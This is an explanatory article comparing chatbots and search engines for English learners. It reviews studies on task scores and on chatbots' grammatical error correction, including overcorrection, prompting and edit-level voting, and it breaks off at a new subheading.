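# Chatbots and search engines as language-learning tools: grammar, vocabulary, paraphrasing, summarising and writing feedback

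## What does a learner get from a search engine, and what from a chatbot?

A search engine, such as Google or Bing, finds existing web pages that match a query. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational program built on a large language model, a statistical model that computes what text is likely to follow the text it has received. Researchers call someone learning a second or additional language an *L2 learner*. L2 learners with a question about English usually consulted a dictionary, a teacher or a search engine before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many now ask a chatbot.

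Suppose a learner has written "We need to discuss about the problem" and wonders whether *about* belongs there. In standard English it does not, because *discuss* takes a direct object. The mistake probably comes from *talk about* and *have a discussion about*, which do take *about*. "Discuss about" is common in the everyday English of India and Nigeria, among other places, so the answer depends a little on which English the learner wants to write. The learner types the same question into a search engine and a chatbot: Is it "discuss about the problem" or "discuss the problem"?

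### Matching a query to pages

A search engine does most of its work before the learner types anything. Google's guide for website owners divides the process into three stages. In the first, *crawling*, automated programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find, because no central registry of web pages exists. In the second, *indexing*, software analyses the text of each page, groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent the group, and records signals such as the page's language and the country it serves. It stores the results in a very large database, the index, though not every page is included. In the third, *serving*, the engine searches the index for pages that match the learner's query and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the learner's location, language and device.

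For the question about *discuss*, the list would typically include a dictionary entry, a few grammar sites and an old forum thread on the same question. Each page has a publisher, and often a named author. The learner can open three of them, check whether they agree, and give more weight to the dictionary than to an anonymous reply.

A search engine ranks pages by estimated relevance and quality. It doesn't test whether a rule about *discuss* is true, so a confidently worded forum post can rank above a better page. A more important limit for language learning is that the engine can return only existing pages, and none of them is about this learner's essay. Many pages cover "discuss about" because it is a frequent mistake, but no page covers the learner's own thirty-word sentence with a tense error, a missing article and an odd choice of verb. The learner has to break that sentence into separate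 questions, find a rule for each and apply the rules by hand, which takes some grammatical vocabulary. The learner also has to suspect a mistake in the first place, because someone who thinks "discuss about" is fine won't search for it.

### Generating an answer

A chatbot's answer comes instead from a language model, which works with *tokens*, or words and pieces of words. During training, a program has the model predict each next token in a huge amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its output, so that it responds to a question rather than merely continuing it.

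When the learner's question arrives, the model computes a probability for every token that could begin the answer. The program selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation with the longer text. If the answer consists of tokens w₁ to wₙ, its probability given the question is a product of these steps:

P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | question, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

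Suppose a chatbot has so far written *The correct form is "discuss*. A well-trained model gives *the* a high probability as the next token and *about* a low one, because edited English contains "discuss the" far more often than "discuss about" and the training text includes many grammar pages that explain this mistake. The next token is usually chosen partly by chance, so the same question can bring differently worded answers. Many recent models also generate intermediate reasoning before the reply, in the same token-by-token way.

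A chatbot that generates text by statistical prediction does not look anything up. Its parameters hold patterns drawn from many texts, so a sentence in its answer has no single source page that the learner could open. Zhang (2025) notes in *Using ChatGPT in Learning Chinese Mandarin* that a search engine retrieves information, whereas ChatGPT predicts text tailored to the prompt, typically without proper citations. This process guarantees that the text is fluent but not that it is true, so a chatbot can state a false rule as confidently as a true one.

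The chatbot, however, can work on text that nobody has seen before. The learner can paste in the whole paragraph and ask for corrections, without knowing the term "transitive verb" or suspecting that *about* is wrong. Unlike a web page, which is fixed, the chatbot can also simplify an explanation that is too hard, give it in the learner's own language, or answer a follow-up question such as whether "discuss on" would be any better.

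A learner who uses a search engine therefore knows the source of the rule but still has to apply it to the sentence, while one who uses a chatbot gets the sentence rewritten and still has to check whether the rule is right. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference in terms of where people find the answer: search engines have long directed them to other sites, while language models give the answer in their own interface.

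### Search engines that write and chatbots that search

That description fits a search engine that returns only a list of links and a chatbot with no web access. By late 2026, few learners use either tool in that form.

Since 2024 Google has placed *AI Overviews*, short answers written by a language model, above the links for many queries. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the company's account of the process. The system first passes snippets from the ordinary ranked results to the model. The model may also run related searches, a step Google calls "query fan-out", to cover parts of the question that the original query missed. It then writes a response from this material, and the system attaches links to pages that support it. Engineers call this general design *retrieval-augmented generation*. The model still produces its answer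 token by token, but its input now includes passages from the web as well as the question.

Unlike a chatbot without web search, an AI Overview can link to sources. A learner might read that "discuss the problem" is correct and see a link to a dictionary. But the model still generates the wording, and it may also generate any example sentences. A learner who wants an *attested example*, a sentence that somebody wrote or said and whose source can be checked, has to open the link and find one there.

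Google also runs *AI Mode*. Rijo's *Explaining AI Mode* (2026) describes it as a separate tab next to Images and Videos that answers in generated prose instead of a ranked list and accepts follow-up questions. *Google Search*, a 2026 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, reports that attaching a photo or file to a query automatically switches the search to AI Mode, and that since May 2026 a box at the bottom of each AI Overview has led into a conversation. A learner who starts with a plain search for "discuss about" can therefore go on to paste in a paragraph for correction without leaving Google, although the list of links still can't work on the learner's own text.

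Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now search the web, read pages and attach links to an answer. Whether they do so depends on the settings and the question, and they may well answer a short grammar query without searching. Learners can check whether the reply includes links, because without them they have no source for the answer.

Usage figures suggest that people are taking up chatbots while continuing to use search engines. In October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported that its Gemini app had reached a billion users, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Google's conversational AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches that month, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb (Goodwin, *Google AI Mode usage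 jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, 2026). Most searches still use the ordinary results page, often with an AI Overview at the top. Pichai said that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones (Kanchwala, *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*). A full question that includes the sentence a learner is unsure about suits a generated answer better than two keywords do.

### Why the version matters

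Search engines and chatbots now change so fast that "the students used Google" or "the students used ChatGPT" no longer adequately describes an experiment. For example, Southern (2026) reports in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that on 12 November 2026 Google gave all AI Mode users a new default model and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions too. Within days, Google extended another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from Ultra subscribers to Pro subscribers and removed the label that showed users which model they had selected. Google confirmed that the removal was intentional and said it was considering how to bring an indicator back, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*. That week, two classmates, one with a subscription and one without, could have asked AI Mode the same question and received answers from different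 models, with no label in the header to show the difference.

What a learner gets from a search engine can also depend on their school. Google provides no switch that turns off its AI search features, only partial workarounds like those collected in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026). Bonggolto (2026) reports in *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* that the Los Angeles school district nonetheless blocked AI Overviews for its students with another company's filter, so they see links where students elsewhere see a written answer. Even with the same account and settings, testers at Common Sense Media got different answers to the same question from one search to the next.

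A study that compares the tools should report the product, the model, the dates, the type of account, the wording of the prompts and whether the chatbot could search the web. It should also report whether the search-engine group saw AI answers above the links. In early 2023, such a study compared a chatbot without web access to a list of pages. With the same design in late 2026, both groups would be using a language model unless the researchers blocked the AI answers.

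Publication dates are a poor guide to what researchers tested. Zhang's 2025 article explains ChatGPT in terms of GPT-3, a model from 2020. An error rate applies only to the model tested. A newer model will probably make fewer errors, but only a new test can show how many. Evidence about what learners do with a ready-made answer, such as whether they read the explanation or just copy the correction, depends less on the model and should stay relevant longer.

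### Looking up, transforming and judging

"Which tool is better?" has no single answer, partly because learners ask for quite different things. Their requests fall into three kinds.

*Looking something up* covers questions about rules and words, such as whether *discuss* takes *about*, what *put off* means in a given sentence, or which verb goes with *decision*. The answers don't depend on the learner's own text and can be found in dictionaries, grammars and everyday usage. A learner can try either tool for these questions and check the answer against another source.

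*Transforming a text* means turning the learner's own words, or a passage they have read, into another version, as in correcting, paraphrasing and summarising. A list of links cannot do any of these. The new version should be good English and keep the original meaning. To correct "We need to discuss about the problem", it is enough to delete *about*. "It is imperative that we address this issue" is also correct English, but the learner did not write it, and it gives them little help in seeing what was wrong. A learner can check in a dictionary whether *about* belongs in the sentence, but not how much of the rest a correction should have left unchanged.

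*Judging a text* means saying whether an essay is any good and how to improve it. A search engine can find marking criteria and model essays, but the learner must then compare the essay with them. A chatbot can comment on the essay itself. But experienced teachers may disagree about the grade and about what the writer should fix first, so the learner has no answer key for checking the chatbot's comments. Bad advice is harder to spot than a wrong grammar rule, because the chatbot may praise a weak argument or fail to mention it.

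A single request can mix all three. A learner who writes "Correct my paragraph and explain the mistakes" is asking for a transformation and for rules. A chatbot may get one right and the other wrong. For example, it could correctly delete *about* but give a false reason for doing so.

### Performance and retention

Psychologists who study learning distinguish how well people do a task now from what they can do later. For a learner using a tool, *performance* is the quality of the work they produce with it, and *retention* is what they still know afterwards without it.

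The quality of an essay does not show how much its writer has learned. The learner from the beginning of this section might paste the essay into a chatbot, accept every change and hand in a better version without "discuss about", but may write the phrase again a week later in an examination room with no computer. A classmate who spent ten minutes reading dictionary pages may hand in a weaker essay and get the phrase right in the examination. The reverse could just as easily happen if the chatbot's explanation made sense to the first learner and the classmate gave up after the second web page.

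To measure what learners have learned from a tool, researchers have to test them without it. A typical study tests learners before the activity, has one group work with the tool and another work without it or with a different one, and then tests everyone unaided. A test on the same day measures short-term learning, but a test some weeks later is better evidence of retention because people forget a good deal in between. The form of the test also matters, because a learner may be able to pick "discuss the problem" from two options (*reception*, or understanding the language one meets) long before they can use the phrase correctly in a new essay (*production*).

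Whether performance or learning matters depends on why the person is using the tool. Someone writing to a landlord about a broken boiler needs a clear message today, so the quality of that message is a good measure of how well the tool served them. If they will also take an exam or discuss the boiler with the landlord in person, they need to use the language without help, and a polished message is a poor guide to what they can now say on their own.

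## What happens when learners do the same tasks with each tool?

Very few researchers have had language learners do the same tasks with a chatbot and with a search engine and compared the results. The closest study is *Search in Transition* (2026), from United International University in Dhaka. Rahman, Hossen and colleagues surveyed 140 university students in Bangladesh about how they prepare for English tests, and had 20 students complete seven test-style tasks in person.

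### Seven tasks, four ways of working

The students summarised a passage, corrected a text with deliberate errors, chose words to complete sentences, paraphrased sentences and answered questions on an academic text. They also wrote a short description of data and a short opinion piece, both modelled on IELTS, an English exam that many universities require for admission. Two raters marked every answer and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

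The researchers then sorted the students into four groups according to the tools they had used.

| Tools used | Score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | 88% | 24 |
| Search engine only | 80% | 31 |
| Both in turn | 90% | 35 |
| Free choice for each task | 82–88% | 25–32 |

Taken at face value, the results show that students who used only a chatbot scored eight points more than those who used only a search engine, in about a quarter less time. Students who used both scored another two points but needed eleven more minutes. Rahman and colleagues attribute this gain to students using the chatbot for drafts and explanations and the search engine to confirm rules. The free-choice row is hard to rank against the others because it gives ranges instead of averages.

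### How far to trust the scores

Rahman and colleagues do not report how many students were in each group. If the groups were equal in size, each had five students, and one student scoring ten points higher would raise a group's average by two points, which is the lead of "both in turn" over "chatbot only". They also give no significance test for the scores, and the only indication of how much students within a group differed is the free-choice group's range of 82–88%. If the other groups varied as little, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about four points between two groups of five. The two-point lead could then be due to chance, but the eight-point gap between chatbot and search would be too large for chance to explain.

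Even if a gap between the groups isn't due to chance, the tool may not have caused it, because the students' groups depended on how they chose to work. Students who check a chatbot's answer against a grammar site may be more careful, or may have better English to begin with, and would perhaps have scored well with either tool. The students who used both also spent the most time on the tasks. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for experience with AI or for digital literacy.

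The averaging is a bigger problem for a learner who wants to know which tool to use for which task. The study gives only an overall score for the seven tasks, with no results for individual tasks even in its appendix. Five of the tasks (summarising, correcting, paraphrasing and the two pieces of writing) ask for text that a chatbot can produce outright. If, to use invented numbers, chatbot users scored 95% on those five and 70% on the vocabulary and reading tasks, while search users scored 75% and 92%, the averages would still be 88% and 80%, even though the search engine was far better for two of the seven tasks. Chatbot users could also have scored higher on every task. None of the tasks asked a tool to comment on a student's essay, so the study provides no evidence about writing feedback.

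It is also unclear whose work the raters were marking. A student with a chatbot could paste in the passage and hand in the summary it produced, while students with a search engine had to write the summary themselves. To some extent, the scores compare a chatbot's English with the English of students who had web pages to consult. The researchers did not test anyone afterwards without the tools, so the scores measure only how well students performed with them.

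The marking scheme covers accuracy, clarity, completeness, appropriateness and efficiency, defined as the time taken. If the raters counted efficiency in the percentage, the search users' slower times lowered their marks as well as appearing in the next column. Rahman and colleagues do not give the weights. They also do not name the chatbot's model version or report whether the search engine showed AI answers above the links, so the experiment would be difficult to repeat.

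*Rethinking Search* (Sayeedi, Haque and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same university, found the same pattern, but its groups were too small to make these results much more convincing. It surveyed 109 students about academic work in general and gave 12 of them a similar set of tasks. Students who used only GPT averaged 83% in 19 minutes, those who used only Google 78% in 24, and those who used both 90% in 30. But eight of the 12 students were in the free-choice group, which left four for the other three groups, so at least two of those averages are one student's score.

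Several numbers are also identical in the two papers. Both report 90% for using both tools and 82–88% for free choice. Both surveys include 72 computer science students, and both give a test statistic of 17.04 for the difference in ease of use. Both also report a chi-square statistic of 2.01 for whether preferences varied with age, gender or department. The p-values given for this result are 0.57 and 0.91, but the stated degrees of freedom would give about 0.92 and 0.96 respectively. Rahman and colleagues neither cite the earlier study nor explain the matches. One or two could be coincidence, but with this many it would be unwise to treat the papers as independent evidence or to rely on the exact figures in either.

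### What students want each tool for

In the survey, 140 students reported how often they used each kind of tool for English test preparation, how satisfied they were with its accuracy, how efficient it was and how easy it was to use. They rated chatbots higher on all four, and the differences were statistically significant (F(1, 139) = 17.05 for frequency, 18.63 for satisfaction, 8.87 for efficiency and 17.04 for ease of use). A larger F value means a difference is harder to explain by chance, but F also grows with the number of respondents, so it doesn't directly show how large the difference is. Rahman and colleagues describe the preference as robust but do not print the average ratings. Dividing each F by 140 and taking the square root gives a standardised difference of between 0.25 and 0.36, which researchers usually call small to medium. Overall, most students preferred to use both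 tools, a smaller number preferred only chatbots, and few preferred only search engines.

In the open answers and interviews, students said they used chatbots to summarise, paraphrase, correct grammar and draft short answers, especially when time was short. They preferred search engines for confirming grammar rules, seeing several examples and consulting sources they trusted. One student found GPT helpful for writing but added, "I still need Google when I want exact rules or examples." The division was roughly between transforming a text and looking something up, so students used both tools for grammar.

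That seems slightly inconsistent with the survey, in which the same population was more satisfied with the accuracy of chatbots than of search engines. Perhaps students were thinking of whole answers when they filled in the questionnaire and of rules when they spoke to the interviewers. Someone who has to reconcile three contradictory web pages may also be less satisfied than someone who gets one clear answer, whether or not that answer is right.

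Students in an earlier study distinguished between the tools in a similar way. For *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 students at an American business school who had just used ChatGPT to learn about one unfamiliar topic and Google to learn about another. The topics were how the internet works and how the power grid works. Students liked ChatGPT for combining information, simplifying it on request and answering follow-up questions. They preferred Google for detail, a range of opinions and sources they could judge for themselves, though several found the number of results overwhelming. One student got keywords from ChatGPT and then searched for them on Google. Another pointed out that Google cannot reword a sentence.

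Some of these students chose a tool according to whether they wanted to learn or to produce something. One preferred Google in the experiment because it was "more of a learning rather than necessarily a writing exercise". Another had compared several sources on the power grid, while ChatGPT had done most of the writing about the internet, and expected to remember more about the power grid. These were impressions, and nobody tested the students' memory later.

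The interviews can show people's reasons but not how common those reasons are, because Divekar and colleagues reported every theme that added something new, even if only one person mentioned it. They also selected students partly for their high self-rated skill with AI, and the students were not taking part to learn a language. Caramancion (2024) found the same broad pattern in *Large Language Models vs. Search Engines*, after asking people to choose a tool for each of 20 situations. Participants tended to pick search engines for direct factual questions and language models for tasks that involved processing language.

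Learners' preferences are useful evidence of what they will do, but poor evidence of which tool gives better answers, because a student who doesn't notice that a chatbot's grammar rule is false has no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it.

### When each student uses both tools

Students in the business-school sessions also wrote essays. A year after the interviews, the same researchers published the marks, apparently from the same 20 students, in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025). Their design avoids several of the problems in the Dhaka study. Each student spent up to ten minutes writing what they already knew about a topic, ten minutes learning about it with one tool, and ten minutes writing about it again from their notes. They then repeated this with the other tool and the other topic. The researchers varied the pairing of tools and topics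 so that an easier topic would not favour one tool. Two science teachers marked the essays without knowing which tool the student had used.

Both tools helped students write better-informed essays than before, and the final essays earned similar marks. The teachers scored seven qualities from 1 to 5, and only accuracy of information differed significantly, at 4.08 after ChatGPT and 3.6 after Google. That result is tentative, because its p-value was 0.04 and one such result can easily turn up by chance among seven comparisons. The test of all seven together did not reach significance (p = 0.07). Spelling, grammar and vocabulary did not differ, and neither did the time students took. But most students were already proficient in English, so their grammar had little room to improve.

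The Dhaka students could use their tool while writing their answers, whereas the American students had to write without it. That may be one reason why the chatbot had an eight-point advantage in the Dhaka study and almost none in the American one. The tasks, students and marking also differed, and 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the contrast is a reason to check, in any such experiment, whether learners could use the tool while writing the marked text.

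### Why direct comparisons are scarce

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned language learners to a chatbot or a web search engine for grammar or writing tasks. The closest is *The Role of Chatbots, Google and Online Dictionaries in Meaning Comprehension*, which tested vocabulary and included Google's English dictionary. Kosmyna's *Your Brain on ChatGPT* and *Chatbot Memory* assigned people to a chatbot or web search, but for essays on general subjects.

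Experiments with language learners usually compare a chatbot with something else:

- In *Explanations from ChatGPT* (2026), 50 intermediate learners of English in Iran all received feedback from ChatGPT, half of them with explanations and half without.
- *FLoRA* (2025) describes a study that randomly assigned university students to different kinds of help with revising their English writing, among them a chatbot, a human expert and automated writing-analysis tools.
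- Learners of Chinese in *Complementing but Not Replacing* prepared for a writing task by talking to GPT-4, talking to a native speaker or thinking alone.
- Thomas and Huntley (2026), in *A cynical pilot study on AI-assisted university student writing development*, compared ChatGPT with self-editing among 93 first-year students in Japan.

Research on search tools has the opposite gap. Yoon, of Ewha Womans University, studied six Korean graduate students in Canada as they wrote an academic assignment with Google, dictionaries and concordancers (programs that search large collections of real texts), but no chatbot. Yoon found that each resource suited particular problems.

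A sound comparison would report each task separately, and that takes more people than the Dhaka study had. Suppose scores on one task typically vary by ten points from student to student (the standard deviation, *s*), and the researchers want a good chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points between two tools. By a common rule of thumb, which assumes an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

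n = 16 × (s / d)²

students. An eight-point difference would take about 25 in each group, and a two-point difference about 400. Having every student use both tools, in varied order and on different versions of the task, reduces the number considerably. If students who do well with one tool tend to do well with the other (a correlation of 0.5), about 13 people in all could reveal the eight-point difference, instead of 50. Gong (2026), in *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models*, shows that such a design is practical even with four conditions: 40 pairs of students each completed four search tasks, with two kinds of AI agent, a search plug-in and ordinary Google. The tasks were not about language learning.

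The researchers would also have to block Google's AI answers, or treat results pages that include them as a third tool. They would need a group that uses no tool, and the delayed test should use new sentences that test the same grammar or vocabulary. Raters should mark the text without knowing which tool the learner used, and the researchers should record what the learner copied, changed or wrote alone.

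For some tasks, even a well-designed experiment can't compare the tools directly. Researchers can test a chatbot's grammar corrections without involving any learners, by giving it thousands of learner sentences and comparing its versions with those of human experts. They can't score a search engine's list of links this way, because its value depends on what a particular learner manages to do with the pages. The evidence for each task therefore has to come mostly from studies of one tool at a time, with different learners, texts and marking schemes. If a chatbot corrects 80% of the errors in one study and learners with a dictionary correct 60% in another, the difference may be due to the tools or to how hard the sentences were.

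## How well do chatbots correct a learner's grammar?

In one paper from the late summer of 2026, six chatbot models repaired at least 97% of the errors in a set of faulty sentences. Another paper from the same period quotes a score of about 65 out of 100 for the previous version of one of those models, well behind a system specially trained for the job. These results are compatible because the researchers used different sentences and counted different things, and because chatbots also change a good deal that was never wrong.

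### How researchers score a correction

Researchers call the task of turning a learner's faulty sentence into a correct one *grammatical error correction*. To test a system, they compare its corrections with those of human experts. The expert's version of a sentence is the *reference*, and some test sets include more than one per sentence. A program, most often ERRANT, compares the learner's sentence with the system's version and splits the difference into separate *edits*, such as *start* → *starts*. An edit counts as right only if the reference contains it too.

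*Precision* (P) is the share of the system's edits that are right. *Recall* (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the system made. A system could get perfect precision by making one safe edit and stopping, or high recall by changing almost everything, so researchers combine the two:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Suppose a learner's paragraph contains ten errors. One system makes 16 edits, 8 of them correct, so its precision is 8/16 = 0.5 and its recall is 8/10 = 0.8. Its F0.5 score is 1.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.54. A second system makes only 7 edits, but 6 are correct.

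| System | Edits | Right | Precision | Recall | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 16 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Cautious | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The cautious system leaves four errors in the paragraph and the eager one leaves two, but the cautious system scores far higher because F₀.₅ weights precision more than recall. With equal weights, the scores would be closer, at 0.71 for the cautious system and 0.62 for the eager one.

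The weighting reflects a view about what harms a learner. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, favour precision because a wrong correction can mislead students about the rules. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, argue that recall is essential in teaching because correction is meant to make students aware of their mistakes. This argument has merit, because a learner who gets back the cautious system's paragraph may well assume the four untouched errors are good English.

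### When a good correction counts as a mistake

Suppose a learner writes "I am agree with you" and the reference correction is "I agree with you". If a chatbot replies "I think you're right", its sentence is good English and has the same meaning. ERRANT still counts the chatbot's changes as wrong edits, which lowers precision, and counts the deletion of *am* as missing, which lowers recall.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores with the preferences of human judges. When the choice was between a free rewrite and a correction from a traditional system that makes small repairs, ERRANT's scores matched the judges' preference only about 40% of the time. Across twelve systems, ERRANT scores correlated weakly with the human ranking (r = 0.39). Adding two sets of fluent corrections turned the correlation negative (r = −0.58), meaning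 that versions people ranked higher tended to score lower.

Labib and colleagues estimated how many of these mismatches are real mistakes. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by training it further on expert corrections. They then took 1,730 of its corrections that differed from the expert's and had two other language models compare the two versions. Human evaluators decided the cases where those models disagreed. The judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 36% of cases and the expert's in 26%, and rated the two equally valid in 38%. They therefore judged about 74% of these GPT-4o corrections to be at least as good as the expert's.

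An ordinary chatbot might not do as well, because it rewrites more freely than a model trained on expert corrections. The judges also only compared two corrections with each other. If GPT-4o had replaced one correct word with another, they could have called the result equally valid, even though the learner had made no mistake there.

### Clear errors and unsuitable words

Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) report the near-perfect result in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*. They built twenty sentences from mistakes that biotechnical science students had made in their English homework. In February 2026 they gave each sentence to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked for a corrected version, a list of errors and an explanation of each error.

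GPT-5.2 corrected all 39 errors in a set of fifteen sentences, and the other models corrected 38 each. Most of the errors were in verb agreement, articles, tenses and prepositions. A typical sentence was "She has degree in the biochemistry and works as researcher at university." The misses were defensible, such as "The researcher" where the reference answer had "A researcher".

One of the fifteen included a point that grammarians disagree on. After *neither the results nor the methodology*, the verb can agree with the nearer noun (*suggests*) or with the whole phrase (*suggest*). GPT-4o used each form in six of twelve runs without mentioning the choice, so a learner who asked twice could have received two different corrections.

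The other five sentences had no grammatical errors. Their fault was one of *register*, the kind of language that suits a setting, because they used everyday words where a biotechnologist would use technical terms. One described what makes tomatoes red as a "fat-liking colored substance" from the "family of plant colors", which helps protect against "heart and blood vessel diseases". This is easy to understand, but a scientist would write *lipophilic* or *fat-soluble*, *pigment*, *carotenoid family* and *cardiovascular diseases*.

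Here the models differed widely. GPT-4o detected 2 of the 19 unsuitable terms (11%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 5, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each detected 15 (79%). GPT-4o made small style changes to the tomato sentence but left all four unsuitable phrases in place. Its reply would have given a student no reason to doubt "fat-liking". Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the phrases and explained why they were wrong for scientific writing.

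#### What a better prompt changed

Šekrst and Kovačić then rewrote the prompt to place the sentence in an English course on food science, after lessons on lycopene (the pigment in question), and to ask for a scientific register. GPT-4o's score rose from 4 to 17 out of 18, on a slightly different count of terms.

They attribute the jump to naming the discipline, topic and register. But the new prompt also told the chatbot to look for lay language in place of technical terms, whereas the old one asked only for errors, and the sentences had none in the ordinary sense. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The English teacher who wrote the new prompt also already knew what was wrong with the sentences. Learners who don't suspect that "fat-liking" is wrong are unlikely to ask about terminology, although they can easily add that a paragraph is for a food science report.

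Next, the researchers tried retrieval-augmented generation, the design behind Google's AI Overviews. They divided two books and some lecture materials into 390 passages of about 800 words and gave the models the ten closest matches along with each sentence. GPT-4o stayed at 17 terms, and GPT-5.2 went from 17 to 18. GPT-5.2 fell to 15 when the passages were shorter or when it received five instead of ten.

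These results come from five sentences about one pigment. GPT-4o's gain of 13 terms is too large to dismiss, but a gain of one term from retrieval could easily be chance. The study counted the unsuitable terms each model found, but not the suitable words it replaced. GPT-5.2 may have replaced many. On GLEU, which measures how closely a correction matches the wording of the reference, it scored 0.49 out of 1 on these sentences with the general prompt and 0.19 with the specialised one. Šekrst and Kovačić attribute the low score to extensive rewriting.

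### Changing what was already correct

*Overcorrection* means changing wording that was already correct. A *minimal edit* fixes the error and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In *Accurate but Natural?*, Woollaston, Flanagan and Ogata (2026) show how much minimal and free corrections can differ. They had the same model correct each of 3,830 short texts by 120 Japanese junior high school students twice. One prompt asked it to fix only mechanical errors, and the other asked for natural, native-like English.

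The students' sentences averaged 8.1 words, compared with 8.2 in the mechanical corrections and 14.1 in the natural versions. One student, describing the silliest thing they had ever done, wrote "I god scolded by my mom. I reflected." The mechanical version changed *god* to *got*. The natural version turned the scolding into "My mom gave me a real earful about it" and *I reflected* into a promise to be more careful, which the student had never mentioned. An automatic comparison of meaning gave this version a similarity score of 0.90 out of 1, so a high score doesn't rule out invented details.

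Woollaston and colleagues had asked for a rewrite, but learners may get one when they ask only for corrections. Models told simply to correct the grammar routinely mix necessary repairs with changes that are a matter of taste, according to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026). Karpo and Chernodub (2026) found the same pattern in seven models in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*. With a plain request to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, recall was high but precision was often below 45%, which means that in those cases more than half of the edits were not in the reference corrections.

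Asking a chatbot for small changes helps, but it still scores below the best model fine-tuned for the task. Karpo and Chernodub cite a result by Türker and Eryiğit, who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make minimal edits and tested it on BEA-2019, a standard set of 4,477 test sentences. Its F₀.₅ score was 64.91 out of 100, compared with 78.70 for the best single fine-tuned model. Staruch and colleagues built that model from Google's Gemma 2 and described it in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025). As training went on, they gave it a growing share of sentences that needed no correction. They also found errors in the standard datasets, so the reference corrections are not always right.

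### Getting a model to change less

#### Instructions and batches

Karpo and Chernodub tried to close that gap by changing the prompt instead of retraining the model. They began with an instruction any learner could copy: "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase." This raised F₀.₅ by 1 to 11 points for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which hardly changed. It also cut recall by 6 to 22 points, meaning the models missed more real errors. Adding eight sample corrections recovered part of that loss for most models. Adding a list of 25 error types helped only two of the strongest models and made most of the others slightly worse.

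The researchers first sent sentences in batches to save time and money, but found that this also reduced overcorrection. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time, and 51% when it received 120 at a time. Precision rose with batch size while recall fell, and batches of about 15 sentences gave the strongest models the best balance. Larger batches also left more awkward phrasing in place. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly, leaving less for stylistic changes, but they did not test this.

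Finally, they used another model to refine the prompt one change at a time, keeping only changes that raised the score. With the resulting prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on BEA-2019, 0.38 points behind the specially trained model. Its precision was 82%, which with that score implies a recall of about 66%, so even with this prompt it did not make about a third of the experts' corrections.

A learner can use the same instruction, and perhaps paste in a whole paragraph instead of one sentence. The sentences in the experiment were unrelated, so it is unclear whether a paragraph would work as a batch does.

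#### Voting on each edit

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, leave the prompt alone and filter the output. Their method relies on the fact that a model chooses words partly by chance:

1. The model corrects the same sentence eight times.
2. ERRANT lists the edits in each of the eight versions.
3. A program counts how many versions contain each edit.
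4. It keeps only the edits that reach a set threshold, such as seven out of eight.
5. It applies those edits to the learner's original sentence.

There are few ways to fix a missing article but many ways to make a sentence smoother, so real corrections should recur more often than stylistic changes. One learner wrote "when the semester start, students can not get away from the sunshine", followed by "beach, and travelling". Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, changed *start* to *starts*, but it also contracted *can not*, added *the* before *beach*, changed *travelling* to the American spelling, and added irrelevant text at the end. With a threshold of seven votes, only *starts* remained. The expert had also changed *get away from* to *get over*, which the vote did not produce.

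On BEA-2019, voting raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 56.3 to 68.7. Precision rose by 19 points, while recall fell by 9. The gains were largest on texts with few errors. On a set of German learner texts that needed many corrections, the same model's score dropped from 55.5 to 48.7 because voting removed too many good edits. An edit that recurs eight times can also be wrong, since a model may apply a false rule consistently.

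#### Overcorrecting on purpose

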